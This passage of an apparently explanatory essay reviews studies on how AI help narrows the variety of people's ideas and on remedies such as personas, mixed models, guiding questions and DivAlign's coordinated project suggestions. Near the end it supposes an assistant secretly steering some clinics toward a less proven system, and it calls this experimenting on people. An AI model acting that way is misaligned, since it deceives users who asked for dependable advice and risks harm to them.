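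| How people produced the hypotheses | Different ideas among 20 |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7.5 |
| Copied one model's answers | 1.8 |
| Copied answers from mixed models and personas | 7.2 |
| Wrote their own, using one model's ideas | 7.7 |
| Wrote their own, using ideas from mixed models and personas | 8.5 |

The sorters grouped hypotheses by meaning, so the gain was in ideas and not only in wording. The result also applies to a group in which everyone uses the remedy. But each figure comes from only two sets of 20, so the differences among the four highest are uncertain. The single model was GPT-5.4 and the mixture contained ten other models, so some of the gain could come from the choice of models.

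The main experiments measured the effects of personas and additional models separately. When people copied hypotheses, adding personas to one model raised diversity by 24% of the unaided level, and adding four more models raised it by another 20%. For stories, the gains were 31% and 15%. Mixing helped less when people did part of the work, presumably because less variety had been lost. When people wrote hypotheses from the AI's ideas, mixing made almost no difference.

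The personas worked because the system gave different ones to different users, whereas developers who all told an assistant to answer as a senior engineer would be using the same persona. It is also unclear whether a random persona would improve practical advice, since a love of crime novels might inspire an unusual explanation for disappearing stars but is no reason to choose a different database.

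Mixing models has a similar limitation, because some users will get a weaker model than they would have chosen, and their programs may be worse. Nguyen and colleagues found that the trade-off with quality and effort depended on the task, how people worked with the AI, and how many people used it.

### Leaving ideas or final wording to people

People can also preserve variety by writing the final text themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity was higher when AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text than when the roles were reversed.

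The earlier experiment, in which people could accept or decline help, shows why they might still prefer to copy. The table gives each group's results as a percentage of the results of people who had no AI. Each row includes the participants who declined help.

| Help on offer | Accepted it | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to copy | 50% | 84% | 124% | 60% |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 94% | 103% | 79% |
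| Ideas only | 67% | 105% | 95% | 88% |

Across the three kinds of help, more diverse solutions were lower in quality and took more time. The small differences could be due to chance, but the difference between copying an answer and receiving only ideas is large. Someone who wants a good answer quickly has little reason to give up one they can copy to make the group's ideas more varied.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* reports a trial that put people at particular stages of an otherwise automated process. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, all by GPT-4 Turbo except for the stage assigned to a person. On an embedding measure, the final stories scored as follows for diversity:

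- 0.21 when people reviewed the drafts
- 0.28 when people wrote the first draft from an AI plan
- 0.36 when people made the plan
- 0.40 when people made the revisions

Stories written entirely by AI averaged 0.19, compared with 0.53 for stories written entirely by people. Someone who only comments on AI's work therefore adds very little variety.

Across the four roles, stories that people revised had the lowest average creativity rating, at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for stories by AI alone. Stories that people planned were rated close to the AI-only stories. But the differences among the roles were not statistically significant, so the evidence that human revision lowers creativity is weak.

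The trial also shows how measured diversity can mislead. In the fully automated process, diversity rose slightly as AI revised the stories, but the revisions mostly reworded or elaborated on the same plot. People more often removed an event or changed its role in the story. An organization that asks AI to rewrite a standard plan several times may get a higher diversity score without getting a different plan.

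This may also explain why the two studies seem to differ on the value of human ideas. When AI writes up people's ideas, the shared wording can make the embeddings more similar even if the ideas remain different. In Hosanagar and Ahn's classroom study, stories that students planned kept their mix of genres after ChatGPT wrote them. In software and business plans, the approach matters more than the prose, so embedding scores may understate how much useful variety human planning preserves.

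### Questions instead of answers

An AI model can also help people develop their own ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) had 486 people find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone and others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways. Experts from a carmaker rated the ideas.

| Help from AI | Quality | Diversity | Mental effort (0–100) |
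|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
| Suggestions for improving an idea | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| Analogies, then questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |
| A rewritten idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas with the least effort, but also the least variety. The questions also improved quality, but without that loss of variety. One participant first proposed using a car's cameras for video calls. After seeing model output about the cameras' ability to see in low light and infrared, the participant changed the idea's purpose to detecting threats to personal security.

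Before the questions, the model had used analogies and facts about the sensors to suggest alternatives, so the trial can't show what questions would do by themselves.

Maier and colleagues also report that ideas became more diverse after people answered the questions (+0.07) and less diverse after the model rewrote them (−0.09). But both figures are based on the distance between the finished ideas and the center of the group's first ideas. If everyone's ideas had shifted in the same direction, that distance could have grown even as the finished ideas became more alike. The diversity figures in the table avoid this problem because they compare finished ideas with one another. By that measure, the question group's ideas were slightly more diverse than those of people without AI and as diverse as those of people using an ordinary chatbot.

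In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products that students might buy for less than £40. The questions again improved quality about as much as rewriting did, and they led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite. This time, however, they led to less variety than the ordinary chatbot. Suggestions were associated with low variety in the first experiment but with high variety in this one. The best way to preserve variety may depend on the task, so a company would have to test the options on its own kind of work.

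### Two assistants at once

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether consulting two assistants helps. The analysis covered 247 people who wrote short essays alone, with either ChatGPT or Claude, or with both. When people used both, each assistant had its own role; on argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

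The researchers used another model to extract the main points from each essay, then compared the points instead of the full text. This makes the measure less sensitive to shared phrasing. Average similarity was 0.735 for people without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

The second assistant appeared to undo the small increase in similarity, but the difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). Essays improved by similar amounts in both AI groups. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants, and one participant complained that suggestions popping up from both made it harder to focus.

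Half the people with one assistant used ChatGPT and half used Claude, so that group already had two models. Spreading people across two models was evidently not enough to keep their ideas as varied as unaided ones. The benefit of the pair, if real, could come from comparing two sets of advice or from the different roles. Kumar and colleagues changed both at once, so they could not tell which mattered.

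### Showing people which answers are common

Users normally see one answer and cannot tell how many other people received it. Khan and Wester's system therefore maps 12 answers to the same prompt, with a yellow zone where they cluster, and lets users set how far a new answer should be from that zone.

Sixteen people tried to interpret the map before hearing an explanation. Only four understood that yellow marked common answers, while six thought it marked the best ones. A map like this could increase convergence if people aim for the yellow zone. A software library's popularity is some evidence of its quality, so a label would have to identify common answers without making them look bad.

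The participants also rated answers that the researchers had already generated, and found the strongly unusual ones more useful than the ordinary ones (3.6 compared with 3.1 out of 5). But they did not use the map to write anything, so the trial does not show whether seeing common answers would make people choose differently. The map also shows what one model tends to produce, not what other users have chosen.

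The participants wanted their work to stand out, but only if it stayed readable. One asked why anyone would write a story that 500 other people had already written, but also said, "I would always choose coherence over creativity."

### Coordinating suggestions across a group

None of these remedies takes account of what other people have already received. Xu and colleagues designed a system called DivAlign that does so for research ideas. It reads each researcher's publications, generates five possible projects for that person, and has a language model score how well each one fits. It then chooses one project per researcher, using the score

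fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest project already chosen.

Suppose one project has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to a colleague's project, and another has a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4. Their scores are 0.62 and 0.67, so the system recommends the second. The researcher gets a project that fits slightly less well but is more distinct within the group.

In a test with the profiles of 95 AI researchers, choosing projects for both fit and variety reduced the average similarity between a project and its nearest neighbor from 0.663 to 0.608, compared with giving everyone their best-fitting project. Average fit hardly changed, falling from 0.774 to 0.773. Fit fell noticeably when the system considered only variety.

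Detailed profiles did not reduce the overlap by themselves. When the model proposed one project per person, nearest-neighbor similarity was 0.704 with a short biography and list of publications, and 0.706 with a detailed profile. Giving specific details, which Collier found changes the answer, may therefore help less when many users have similar details. The overlap increased slightly when a stronger model generated the projects, and it also grew with the number of researchers.

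Similarity between project descriptions is an imperfect measure of whether the research would differ. In a separate comparison, 16 researchers more often preferred DivAlign's sets of projects to the simpler method's for breadth, distinctness and quality. But the same language model generated the projects and judged their fit, and nobody carried them out.

This remedy, unlike an instruction to avoid the obvious answer, should work better as more people use it, because the system can avoid more duplicates. But it needs a coordinator with a record of what everyone has received. A university department might accept that, but competing companies may not want to reveal their plans. Two coordinators without access to each other's records might also recommend the same projects to their groups.

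### Who should try the less common option

A coordinator could go further and assign a few teams to options that hardly anyone has tried. None of these trials did this with real teams. In principle, this approach would need fewer volunteers than making everyone's advice more varied, since all the other teams can learn from one team's test.

Researchers keep 99.9% of their fit on average with DivAlign, but some may lose more than others. DivAlign first picks the highest-scoring project across all researchers, then repeats this with those who remain. People whose projects it picks later have more existing projects to avoid, so they are more likely to lose their first choice.

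In the earlier example with 100 teams, the other 99 could cover the testing team's expected loss of 0.8 by paying about 0.008 each. A research funder or an industry group could collect the money, but the team would also have to publish its results, including failures.

AI companies could pay for some exploration themselves. They could have agents build the same small application with several less common libraries, test the results, and use what they learn to improve the default recommendation. This would avoid risking a customer's project, but short tests would be little help in predicting whether a library's developers will still maintain it in five years.

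It is reasonable for many users not to try unconventional solutions. If a clinic experiments with its records system, it has to deal with any failure, while most of the benefit would go to others.

An assistant that secretly gave some clinics a less proven system would be experimenting on people who had asked for dependable advice. It could instead recommend the standard option and offer the less common one separately, stating its risks and any compensation. Teams building prototypes would be better suited to such trials, because they can abandon a poor choice before anyone depends on it.
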